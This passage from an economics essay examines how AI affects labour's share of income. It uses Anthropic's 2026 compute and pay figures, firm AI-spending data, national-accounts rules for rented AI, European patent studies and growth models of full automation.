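Companies that build AI models have some of the highest ratios, because they need compute (the processing power that AI systems run on) both to develop models and to serve users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the most detailed figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a share prospectus filed in October, and in an update a week later.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts the figure for the third quarter alone at $9.9 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports total operating costs of $17.5 billion for that quarter, including a $2 billion charge for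 matching employees' donations to charity.

The spending that remains after compute covers staff pay, marketing, legal fees, offices and everything else. Unless the infrastructure line includes some pay, staff pay can't exceed this remainder, so dividing compute by the remainder gives a minimum for the ratio of compute to pay.

Anthropic's profit figures give a rough estimate of the cost of paying its staff in shares. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $0.6 billion. Its adjusted profit, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges, was 15 per cent of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. Subtracting the $2 billion donation charge from the $3.1 billion difference leaves about $1.1 billion for share-based pay. The same calculation works for the earlier quarters, though the result may include some smaller charitable gifts.

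| Anthropic, 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All other operating costs, without the $2 billion charge | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Share-based pay within those other costs | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Compute per dollar of other costs | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Compute per dollar of other costs, without share-based pay | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

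Anthropic therefore spends more on compute than on its staff, and probably a good deal more, since its other costs include more than pay. But this comparison excludes later gains in the value of employees' shares, because under American accounting rules companies generally record a share grant at its value on the day they make it. Sacra gives Anthropic's valuation as $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, so employees who received shares early have gained far more than the accounts show as a cost.

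#### Prices and quantities

Part of the ratio's rise from 1.1 to 1.7 in the third quarter came from higher prices rather than greater use of compute. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If the same capacity had cost $3 billion under a multi-year contract, the ratio would have been 1.4.

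Anthropic's spending on compute has fallen sharply relative to its revenue. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third. The ratio was high in 2025 mostly because Anthropic was paying for models before it had many customers.

The company is still spending ahead of its sales. It has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its compute bill in the third quarter was about $39 billion at an annual rate, so the contracts imply a large increase. Customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's commitments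 could squeeze margins if demand slows. The ratio of compute spending to staff pay would then stay high because the company had overestimated demand.

#### Serving customers and doing research

Anthropic's spending on compute covers two activities. Some of the compute is used to answer customers' requests, and this part grows with sales. Researchers use the rest to train new models and run experiments. To learn whether machines are becoming more important than people in AI research, one would compare spending on the second part with researchers' pay.

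The total sets only a loose limit on the ratio for research. In the third quarter, research compute would have cost more than all non-compute expenses only if it made up over 57 per cent of the compute bill, or over 46 per cent if share-based pay is excluded. The ratio for research could therefore be above or below one, even though the ratio for the whole company is well above one.

#### How much of the AI sector's income goes to labour?

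Anthropic spent at most 64 cents of each dollar of sales on pay in the first quarter of 2026, 43 cents in the second and 33 cents in the third. The true shares could have fallen faster or more slowly than these limits. But revenue more than tripled while the costs that include pay less than doubled, so labour's share of sales has very probably shrunk.

Anthropic's labour share depends on whether it rents or owns its compute, because value added excludes what a firm buys from others. If it rented all its compute, its value added in the third quarter would be at most $7.1 billion, which is $17.0 billion of revenue minus $9.9 billion of compute. If all its other costs were pay, its labour share would be 80 per cent. If it owned the data centres instead, the compute bill would mostly stay in value added as depreciation and profit, and the labour share would be little more than 33 per cent with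 the same staff and pay. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with its own dedicated infrastructure. To the extent that it owns the equipment, its labour share will fall even if its staff and pay stay the same.

Part of the compute bill also goes to wages, because Anthropic's suppliers employ chip designers, construction crews and data-centre technicians. If suppliers paid a fifth of the $9.9 billion to their own staff, labour would receive up to 45 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's sales instead of 33.

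Some AI companies also buy computing from their own investors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly had costs of $34 billion in 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* estimates that close to half went to Microsoft, which is its largest compute supplier and one of its investors. Google also invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it. A supplier that owns part of its customer may charge less in return for a larger stake, or charge more, and then the bill is a poor measure of what the compute is worth.

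### Companies that buy AI

Firms outside the AI industry are better evidence about the wider economy. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, measures what its business customers spend on AI tools and compute. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) reports Ramp's figures for June 2026 and compares them with an American software engineer's pay of roughly $16,000 a month.

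| | AI spending per employee per month | Relative to an engineer's pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1 per cent of firms | $7,500 | 47% |
| Top 10 per cent of firms | $611 | 4% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | 0.07% |

The two upper figures are probably cut-offs, not averages. If firms in the top 1 per cent averaged $7,500, they alone would lift the average for the top 10 per cent to at least $750, which is more than the $611 reported.

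Even the heaviest users spent less on AI than on people. If benefits add as much to an engineer's pay as they do nationally, she costs about $19,400 a month, and the top figure in the table drops to 39 per cent. For the median firm, the right comparison is the average American worker, whose pay and benefits come to about $8,000 a month. The firm's AI spending is about 0.14 per cent of that, enough to buy a $20 monthly subscription for little more than half the staff.

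By the reasoning at the start of this section, a median firm that used 10 per cent more AI would gain about as much output as it would from adding 0.014 per cent to its staff. That may be too low, because some AI comes inside other software and is not billed separately, and some employees use free versions. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, which probably makes the figures too high.

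A few heavy users can dominate an average. The top 1 per cent of firms alone would add at least $75 to the average across firms, more than six times what the median firm spends. If the average rises from $100 to $200, AI could be spreading through the economy, or a handful of software companies could have doubled their spending on AI.

#### Spending caps

Among the top 1 per cent, AI spending per employee grew by 14.1 per cent in the month before Ramp's report. At that pace it would have passed an engineer's monthly pay of $16,000 within six months. But several large companies found that their AI bills were growing faster than the benefits. Uber used up a year's AI budget in four months, then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month, about 9 per cent of an engineer's pay, according to Research & Development World. A senior Uber executive questioned whether the extra use was producing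 features that customers valued. Walmart introduced similar limits.

Another article in Research & Development World describes a brief fashion for "tokenmaxxing", in which firms encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible with few controls on cost. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI companies bill for. Some firms, including Microsoft, later set caps.

The theory behind the ratio assumes that whoever decides how much AI to use compares its cost with what it adds. With no cap, an employee using a company account pays nothing for another request, so she may keep going after further use adds less than it costs the company. The ratio then overstates what AI adds at the margin, and Ramp's June figures may come from the time when this was common. A uniform cap can make the ratio understate it instead. If one engineer could usefully spend $4,000 a month and her colleague only $200,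 a limit of $1,500 stops the first from using AI as much as she usefully could, while the second can still overspend.

Prices can also move the ratio without any change in what AI does. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 at $2 and $10. If the smaller model is good enough for a task and uses the same number of tokens, a firm can do the same work for a fifth of the price. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion because customers used much more.

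### Data centres against the national pay bill

Large cloud companies buy the computers that everyone else rents, so their investment roughly shows how spending on AI compares with pay. In *Compute-to-Labor Ratio*, Poleg divides the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle over four quarters by the pay of all American employees over the same period. He finds that the spending is growing much faster than pay. American employees receive about $16.4 trillion a year, so every $164 billion of capital spending equals 1 per cent of their pay. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes its suppliers over a year equals about 0.4 per cent of that pay.

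Until November 2026, Poleg estimated annual spending by multiplying the latest quarter by four, which overstates the year's total because spending is growing quickly. If a company spends 100, 120, 140 and 160 in successive quarters, it has spent 520 over the year, but four times the last quarter is 640.

He presents the ratio as a comparison of scale and does not claim that the machines replace the workers whose pay he counts. The ratio is also limited as a measure of income, because capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years, while pay buys one year's work. A server that costs $100, lasts five years and has to earn its owner 10 per cent costs about $30 in its first year, so using the purchase price overstates that year's cost more than threefold. The five companies also build outside the United States, and some of their capital spending goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's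 warehouses.

### Can compute replace researchers?

Research & Development World reports that Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said his team's compute costs are "far beyond the costs of the employees". This could mean that machines now do most of the team's work, or that his researchers, like particle physicists, need very expensive equipment and would be useless without it. The ratio of compute spending to pay is the same in both cases. They differ in the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

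In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate that elasticity using 2014 to 2024 data on spending by the AI developers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They wanted to know whether AI that does the work of researchers could speed up its own improvement without more chips. It could if compute and researchers are good substitutes, because a large supply of AI researchers would then make up for a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, the chips limit progress however many researchers there are.

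They used the method from the grain economy. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They measured how much each company increased its compute per researcher in response, and found an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

They then redefined compute, assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models because results from small models may not carry over to large ones. So they divided each company's research compute by the compute needed to train a leading model. The estimated elasticity dropped to about zero, which makes compute and researchers strict complements.

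An example with invented numbers shows how the same spending can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 400 times as much of it per researcher. That implies an elasticity of 2.6. Now suppose the leading models have also become 400 times larger. Each researcher can then run the same number of full-size experiments as before. Each experiment costs 40 times as much relative to a researcher's wage, but the company has not cut back on experiments, so the elasticity is zero.

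In both versions, spending on compute rises fortyfold relative to pay, in the first because the company bought more compute once it became cheap, and in the second because it paid more for compute it could not do without. Which version is more accurate depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and that probably varies with the question. They may be able to detect an improvement to the way a model handles its data in a small test, but not a problem that appears only in very large models.

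The sample is also small, with fewer than thirty yearly observations across the four companies, because Anthropic was founded in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023. The method assumes that each company could buy as much compute as it wanted at the going price, which does not fit years when chips were scarce.

Since 2024 developers have also begun to run AI agents that write code and help design experiments, a use of compute that neither definition captures. Anthropic warns in its updated prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. Compute that runs agents does the work of staff, while compute that runs experiments is a resource that staff and agents use in their work. A developer could move much of its compute from experiments to agents without changing its total bill or its ratio of compute to pay.

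## Does AI already show in national income figures?

AI has probably caused only a small part of the labour share's record lows in 2025 and 2026. The share had been falling for two decades before companies could buy AI agents, and its latest drop is due more to rising prices than to firms needing fewer workers. But AI's effect is also hard to see, because statisticians record the income from a machine where its owner is, not where a firm uses it.

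### Timing and prices

In a November 2026 speech, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said labour's share of US national income began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). He said the decline sped up after the pandemic and was especially steep over the past year. Changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital explain some of the decline, he said, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

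Profits outgrow pay when firms produce more per hour without raising wages to match, so it matters when the productivity gains began. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks they largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and reduced hiring by firms that had taken on too many people. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) dates the faster productivity growth to the pandemic, when a worker shortage led firms to invest in labour-saving technology and many new businesses opened. In December 2025 only 17 per cent of American businesses, and about 30 per cent of those with more than 250 employees, told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Barr saw little evidence that AI had affected wage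 growth or the distribution of income.

Both men spoke before the release of the figures for the third quarter of 2026, which show output per hour growing faster. If that continues, the argument from timing gets weaker.

Prices explain most of the drop in labour's share in the year to mid-2026. Faster growth in output prices accounts for about three-quarters of the difference from the year before, and slower growth in hourly pay accounts for the rest. Daco attributes the inflation to oil, and fossil fuel producers had the largest rise in profits among the industries Baker lists.

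Joel Prakken regards a falling labour share as the marker for AI agents, but his labour share series for Haver Analytics, which leaves out production taxes, shows no decline between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. He acknowledges that the effect may be hidden in a few industries or may need more time to appear.

Prakken's data stop just before the official labour share fell from 53.7 to 52.8 per cent. His measure, which leaves production taxes out of value added, probably fell too. Those taxes were about 9 per cent of the sector's value added in the second quarter, and they would have had to be about 7.5 per cent a quarter earlier for his measure to have held steady. A rise of a fifth in one quarter is unlikely without a major new tariff.

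Evidence on jobs only weakly supports the idea that AI is already cutting the national pay bill. Barr cites a study of payroll records in which employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell relative to that of both their experienced colleagues and early-career workers in other fields. But early-career workers earn less than their seniors, so losing some of those jobs reduces total pay only slightly. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that employers blamed AI for about 40 per cent of layoffs in May 2026, against 4.5 per cent in 2025. Payrolls still grew that month, and a company cutting staff may prefer to blame AI rather than poor sales.

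Firms' spending on AI is also small next to the income that workers have lost. The US labour share fell by about 1.8 points in the year to mid-2026, which is worth roughly $450 billion a year. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the world spent $72 billion on AI software and services in 2025, or about $206 billion including AI features and agents inside older business software. To account for the whole fall, AI would have had to remove more than two dollars of American pay for every dollar spent on it worldwide.

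AI could in principle have lowered labour's share of income. A firm that pays $1,000 for AI to do $5,000 worth of work keeps the difference, at least until competitors force its prices down. Spending on AI has also grown quickly, and Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $68 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. But firms that saved this much labour would have produced more per hour, and growth in output per hour sped up only after most of the fall in labour's share.

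### Profits and investment

The case that AI already shows in national income figures rests on where profits and investment are going. Jessica and Jonathan Wachter estimate that the five largest cloud companies raised capital spending from roughly $380 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026, according to Windfall Trust's summary of their study.

In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that AI spending crowds out investment in housing and factories. A data centre employs very few people for what it costs, while the same money would employ far more in a factory or an office building. The shift therefore lowers the demand for labour, even if AI never replaces anyone. Krugman expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment. He agrees that the labour share was already falling before the boom, and thinks AI will make it fall faster.

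The mechanism is plausible, but much of its effect on the labour share is delayed. Roytburg reports that American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import, so buying it adds nothing to GDP. It affects the division of income only once it is earning money for its owner.

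A rough calculation gives the size of that later effect. If a server that costs $100 has to earn its owner about $30 in its first year, $450 billion worth of servers has to earn $135 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of the nonfarm business sector's value added. The labour share would fall by about 0.3 points if all of that were extra output and pay stayed the same, or by 0.5 points if all of it came out of wages. About two-thirds of the $30 is depreciation, so the net capital share would rise by much less than the gross one. One year's servers cannot explain a fall of 1.8 points, but the effects of several years' purchases would accumulate.

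AI companies' low labour shares could also lower the national average. In the Wachters' model, the AI sector makes up roughly 3 per cent of GDP. If that sector paid 33 per cent of its value added to workers and the rest of the economy paid 51 per cent, the national labour share would be about half a percentage point lower than without the sector. This probably overstates AI's effect, because many of these companies were already large and paid workers a small share of their income before the boom.

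The Wachters' main result is that AI companies' investment implies they expect the AI sector's productivity to rise by about 170 per cent. This assumes that the companies invest until another data centre would earn nothing extra. Companies that are overbuilding, or racing to shut out rivals, would spend just as much with less reason, so the figure measures confidence in the future, not present income.

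In later speeches, Barr argues that the outcome depends on competition. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) suggests that a few firms may dominate, because more data and computing power make a model much better, which favours the largest developers, and because developers can use AI to improve their next AI. He still found little evidence of economy-wide job losses.

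In November Barr described two possible paths, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If AI companies keep competing, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did, and the gains would spread. If a few companies come to dominate, more income would go to the owners of machines that replace workers, and the labour share would keep falling. He was not predicting either path. He said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he saw signs of it among younger and less experienced ones.

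Daco is gloomier about labour's share itself, and sees no reason why it should stop falling at 50 per cent. Profit margins reached a record 14.9 per cent of GDP in the second quarter. In the 1990s a few companies also took the early gains from new technology, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Roytburg points out that there is no guarantee AI will follow the same timetable.

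### When a firm rents its AI

Most firms that use AI pay a supplier for access rather than owning it. Statisticians treat the fee as a purchase from another business, like an electricity bill. Bontadini and colleagues show how this moves income from one set of accounts to another.

The example firm has value added of 600, of which 360 is pay. Suppose it earns 50 of the remaining 240 from computers and software it owns, before deducting depreciation. It then sells them and rents the same system from a supplier for 50 a year. Its purchases from other firms rise from 400 to 450, so its value added falls to 550. For simplicity, the supplier has no staff and buys nothing from other firms.

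| | Firm owns the system | Firm rents the system | Supplier | Firm and supplier together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value added | 600 | 550 | 50 | 600 |
| Pay | 360 | 360 | 0 | 360 |
| Labour share | 60% | 65.5% | 0% | 60% |

The firm's labour share rises by more than five points, even though the same people use the same software. Total income does not change, because the supplier now records the income that the firm used to record as its own.

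The distortion is worse when AI replaces people. Suppose the firm cuts its pay bill by 50 and spends the 50 on AI. If it owned the AI, its value added would still be 600 and its labour share would fall from 60 to 51.7 per cent. If it rents the AI, its value added is 550 and its labour share falls only to 56.4 per cent. More than half of the fall is missing from its accounts, though not from the national total. An economist who compared industries by how much AI they rent would therefore underestimate how much work AI had taken from people.

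The national total stays the same only if the supplier is in the same country. When a German firm rents AI from an American company, the 50 moves from German to American value added. The switch would raise Germany's labour share and lower America's even if no one worked differently.

#### Supplier profits

Bontadini and colleagues warn that the total can also mislead when suppliers earn more than a competitive return, for example because they have few rivals. If the supplier charges 70 for a system that costs 50 to provide, and the firm accepts a lower profit, the firm's value added falls to 530 and the supplier's rises to 70. The total is still 600 and the labour share is still 60 per cent, because the extra 20 has only passed from the firm's owners to the supplier's.

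If the firm instead charges its own customers 20 more, total value added rises to 620 and the labour share falls to 58.1 per cent. That figure correctly describes who received the income. But the higher capital share is not evidence that machines are doing more, because the price of AI has risen while the amount in use has not changed.

#### The 2025 rules

The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, addresses part of the problem. If a firm has a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware and bears the risk of running it, statisticians should now treat the hardware as the firm's investment. A software licence of a year or more also counts as the firm's asset, even if the software runs on someone else's computers. Under these rules, a firm that spent 50 renting AI on such terms would again have value added of 600.

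The new rules do not cover the usual ways of buying AI, which are paying by the token and subscribing without a long-term dedicated contract. It is also hard to find out where the service comes from, because cloud companies constantly shift work between data centres. Guidance from October 2025 recommends that statisticians simply record who paid whom.

Value added also depends on what a firm uses rented AI for. If the firm spends 50 on building its own model that will last for years, the model is an investment, and statisticians should add it to the firm's output. Output then rises by 50 along with purchases, and value added returns to 600. In practice, statisticians would first have to work out how much of a cloud bill was for building something and how much was for everyday use, which the bill does not show. Bontadini and colleagues add that firms also spend a lot on reorganising their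 work around AI, much of it in staff time, and official accounts do not count this as investment.

### American software since 1987

Bontadini and colleagues used American data for 1987 to 2024 to measure how much of the nonfarm business sector's income goes to digital capital, and where. The share going to software, which they define to include research on software and AI, began to rise sharply in 2017.

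A large part of the rise in the digital share was inside the software industry. In the rest of the economy the share rose only modestly, mostly because manufacturers and research companies were doing more software research of their own. The software-producing industries make up only about 6 per cent of the nonfarm economy, so even a 10-point fall in their labour share would lower the overall nonfarm labour share by just 0.6 points.

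They next added back what firms in the rest of the economy paid for cloud services, as if those firms owned the machines they rented. This raised the digital share there appreciably and narrowed the gap with the software industry. Other industries therefore use more digital capital than the official figures show, as the example firm's accounts would lead us to expect.

The cloud figures come from a market research company and do not separate AI from ordinary storage and computing. A retailer that moved its old servers to the cloud in 2019 counts the same as one that began using an AI agent in 2024. On the other hand, the adjustment covers only what firms paid, and leaves out any value of AI models that statisticians have not counted as investment.

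The income share of software is also partly an estimate. Statisticians know how much income goes to all capital, and divide it among types of capital using the amount and estimated rental price of each. A company that spends heavily on training models therefore raises the software share whether or not the models make money. The rise since 2017 shows that firms have been building up software very quickly. But it began five years before ChatGPT, and the data end before the lows of 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence about generative AI.

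### European regions that invent AI

A more direct approach is to compare places with more and less AI. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, did this for 273 regions between 2000 and 2017. They measured AI by each region's stock of AI patent applications per worker. The labour share, measured as employees' pay divided by regional value added, averaged 52 per cent.

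Their method allows for the fact that income shares change slowly. It relates a region's labour share each year to its share the year before, and to its AI patents in both years. The long-run effect is then:

long-run effect = (effect of this year's patents + effect of last year's patents) ÷ (1 − part of the share that carries over)

About 78 per cent of a region's labour share carries over from one year to the next. If the two patent effects add up to −0.003, the long-run effect is −0.003 ÷ 0.22, or about −0.014, which is the elasticity found in the simplest version of the model. A region with 1 per cent more AI patents per worker therefore ends up with a labour share 0.014 per cent lower. Doubling the patents per worker lowers a share of 52 per cent by about half a percentage point.

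The estimates allow for fixed differences between regions and for shocks that hit all regions in the same year. Some versions also control for other kinds of patents, research spending, equipment and the size of manufacturing, among other things. In the main results, the elasticity stays between −0.011 and −0.013 in five of the six versions with added controls, including the one that controls for total productivity, and shrinks to −0.005 in the sixth.

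Minniti and colleagues report that the labour share falls by 0.5 to 1.6 per cent for each doubling of AI patents. They estimate that AI may have lowered the average labour share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. This is a small effect, and the middle of the range is about a tenth of the drop in the United States in the year to mid-2026.

Patents show where companies invent AI, not where people use it. This matters because income from AI is recorded with the supplier. A region with AI developers would have a lower measured labour share simply because it collects fees from elsewhere, and the regions paying those fees would have a higher one. Minniti and colleagues find that the concentration of AI invention in a few firms does not drive their result, but that does not rule out income moving between regions in this way.

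AI patents were also very rare in most of Europe. Half of the observations had fewer than one per million workers, while the top 1 per cent had 120 or more. The method treats a rise from one patent to two like a rise from 60 to 120, though the first is unlikely to affect anyone's pay. The data include no patents for generative AI, because companies began patenting it only in 2017.

The effect was larger for workers with medium or high education than for those with little. It came mainly through lower wages for the first two groups, while a small rise in employment partly offset the loss for the least educated. A follow-up study by Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) finds that AI invention lowered the cost of highly skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones by nearly 7 per cent on average. About half of this fall came from wages and half from employment, and most of it came from countries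 that specialise in AI.

If generative AI follows the same pattern, it could change the labour share more than its effect on the number of jobs would suggest, because highly educated workers earn more. They are also more likely to use AI. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43 per cent of American workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the past month, compared with 10 per cent of those with at most a high school education.

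## Under what conditions would the labour share fall towards zero?

For the labour share to fall towards zero, machines would have to be able to do every task that limits output. Owners would have to be able to build more machines without running short of any other input, and they would have to keep investing however many machines they already had.

If people are still needed for even one task that limits output, machines make the other tasks cheap, spending shifts to the task people do, and labour keeps a share of income. If land or energy stays scarce, labour's share can still vanish, but much of the income may go to the owners of that resource instead of machine owners. If owners stop investing because another machine would not earn enough to justify its cost, labour's share settles above zero, though perhaps not far above.

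### When compute can do all the work

Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on displacement and new tasks, works out the case where all of this holds. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), he assumes that developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with compute. Each kind of work then takes some amount of compute, which may be small for a tax return and enormous for a session with a therapist. He treats the "human touch" as replaceable, but only with more compute. He counts the energy needed for physical work as part of compute, and he assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit.

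He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, scientific research or logistics, has to grow for output to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and the work of judges as possible examples.

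Suppose people made all the decisions and compute did all the other work. As compute grew, the economy would have more and more of everything except decisions, so the value of one more decision would rise until it exceeded the cost of making it with compute. Firms would then use compute for decisions too. In the same way, compute eventually enters every kind of bottleneck work. People may still do some of this work, but they no longer limit how much of it gets done.

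From then on, a worker whose job would take five units of compute saves the economy five units, which firms can use elsewhere. People and machines therefore form a single pool:

output = value of a unit of compute × (machine compute + compute needed to replace all human work)

Restrepo's full formula adds a term for supplementary work that people keep. That term has an upper limit, because firms would automate the work if paying people to do it cost more than the compute needed.

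Before AGI, more machines made each worker more productive. In the new formula, machines only add to total output, so a worker earns what it would cost to do the same work with compute, however much compute there is. For example, if replacing all human work takes one unit of compute and each unit produces 100 of output, wages total 100.

| Machine compute | Output | Total pay | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
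| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Total pay is the same in every row. The labour share falls because the income from compute grows and pay does not.

Restrepo also proves that total pay can't end up lower than it was before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce what they used to earn. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if competition has already put everyone where they add most. The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also needed land, they would have to outbid the owners of data centres for it.

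The size of the compute stock matters as much as the invention. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) estimate that Nvidia's chips could support about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026 if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The world's population, at roughly 8 billion, is 800 times larger, but that capacity has doubled about every ten months. If it kept doubling at that pace, machine compute would match all human brains in about eight years, and Restrepo's formula would then give a labour share of at most 50 per cent. Ten years later, the share would be below 0.1 per cent.

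These dates are very uncertain. The estimate assumes that a brain performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Restrepo cites figures up to a thousand times higher, and the highest would double the wait to about sixteen years. Automating physical work would also require robots and energy to grow as fast as computing power.

### When machines can do most tasks but not all

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the years before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that the hardest task machines can do gets harder at an exponential rate. The tasks are weak links, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If there is a limit to how hard human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh think a limit is plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If there is no limit,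 some tasks always remain for people.

People can lose their bargaining position well before machines can do every task. Suppose production requires ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. The economy has 100 workers and machines that can do the work of 300.

| Tasks machines can do, out of ten | Machines, in workers' worth of work | Pay of a worker relative to a machine doing the same amount | Labour share |
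| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 300 | 1.7 times | 36% |
| 8 | 300 | Same | 25% |
| 8 | 900 | 5.1 times | 36% |
| 10 | 900 | Same | 10% |

With seven of the ten tasks automated, each machine task gets 43 units of work and each human task only 33, so human work is scarce and earns more than machine work. With eight automated, 100 people are too many for the two remaining tasks, so some move into tasks that machines also do, and every task gets 40 units. A worker then earns the same as a machine for the same work, even though machines still can't do two of the tasks. If owners triple the number of machines, work on those two tasks becomes scarce again and the labour share recovers.

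Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. They simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | No limit to difficulty, and machines take over a steady fraction of tasks | Rise for ever, at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
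| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse sooner, while output grows about ten times faster than usual |
| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks at once, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover and rise with output |

Labour keeps a share in the first and last scenarios because people still have tasks that limit output. In the two AGI scenarios, a worker is worth no more than a machine that does the same work, and the labour share shrinks as the number of machines grows. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) attributes the differences between the scenarios to how complex human tasks are and how fast AI improves.

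New tasks for people don't change the outcome in this model, although they offset automation in the United States for forty years after the Second World War. Korinek and Suh treat a new job as a new mixture of old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, combines deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the answer. Once machines have all the old abilities, they can do any new job as soon as it appears. Trammell and Korinek agree, because people have a finite set of abilities, but they add that new tasks could make full automation take longer than a count of today's tasks suggests.

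Trammell and Korinek also show that full automation could come about without a sudden breakthrough. If a machine that could replace any worker is possible, however expensive, steadily rising wages eventually make it worth buying. Suppose the machine costs $500,000 a year and a worker costs $100,000. Nobody would use it at first, but if wages grew by 2 per cent a year and the machine's cost stayed the same, it would cost less than a worker after about 80 years.

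### Which assumptions drive the fall

The labour share can approach zero even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. According to Trammell and Korinek's survey, this happens if the elasticity of substitution is above one and the quantity of machines grows without limit. In the grain economy, where machines start with 40 per cent of income, an elasticity of 1.5 would bring labour's share down to 13 per cent after a thousandfold rise in machines per worker, and to 1.5 per cent after a millionfold rise. With the elasticities below one that economists find in past data, more machines would raise labour's share.

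| Case in Trammell and Korinek's survey | Labour share in the long run |
| --- | --- |
| Machines replace people easily throughout production | Falls to zero |
| The same, with land taking a constant share of income | Falls to zero |
| Machines build machines, but consumer goods still need people in a Cobb–Douglas mix | Stays constant |
| Machines replace people only in research | Probably stays above zero |

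In the third case, the labour share stays constant only if the elasticity in consumer goods is exactly one. If it were slightly higher, the labour share would fall, and if it were lower, labour would limit the growth of consumption. Trammell and Korinek therefore set the case aside as a technical possibility.

Even when machines are perfect substitutes for people, the labour share falls towards zero only if people save enough. Suppose a machine produces output worth 30 per cent of its price each year and loses 10 per cent of its value to wear. If people save half of all income, the number of machines keeps growing and the labour share falls towards zero. If they save only a fifth, the number of machines grows until replacing worn-out ones uses up all the saving, and the labour share settles at 40 per cent.

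Trammell and Korinek doubt that saving would collapse, because the interest rate would rise to match what machines earn. Income would also shift from workers to capital owners, who tend to save more, though the capital may end up with retirees who spend it.

### Capital in the 22nd century

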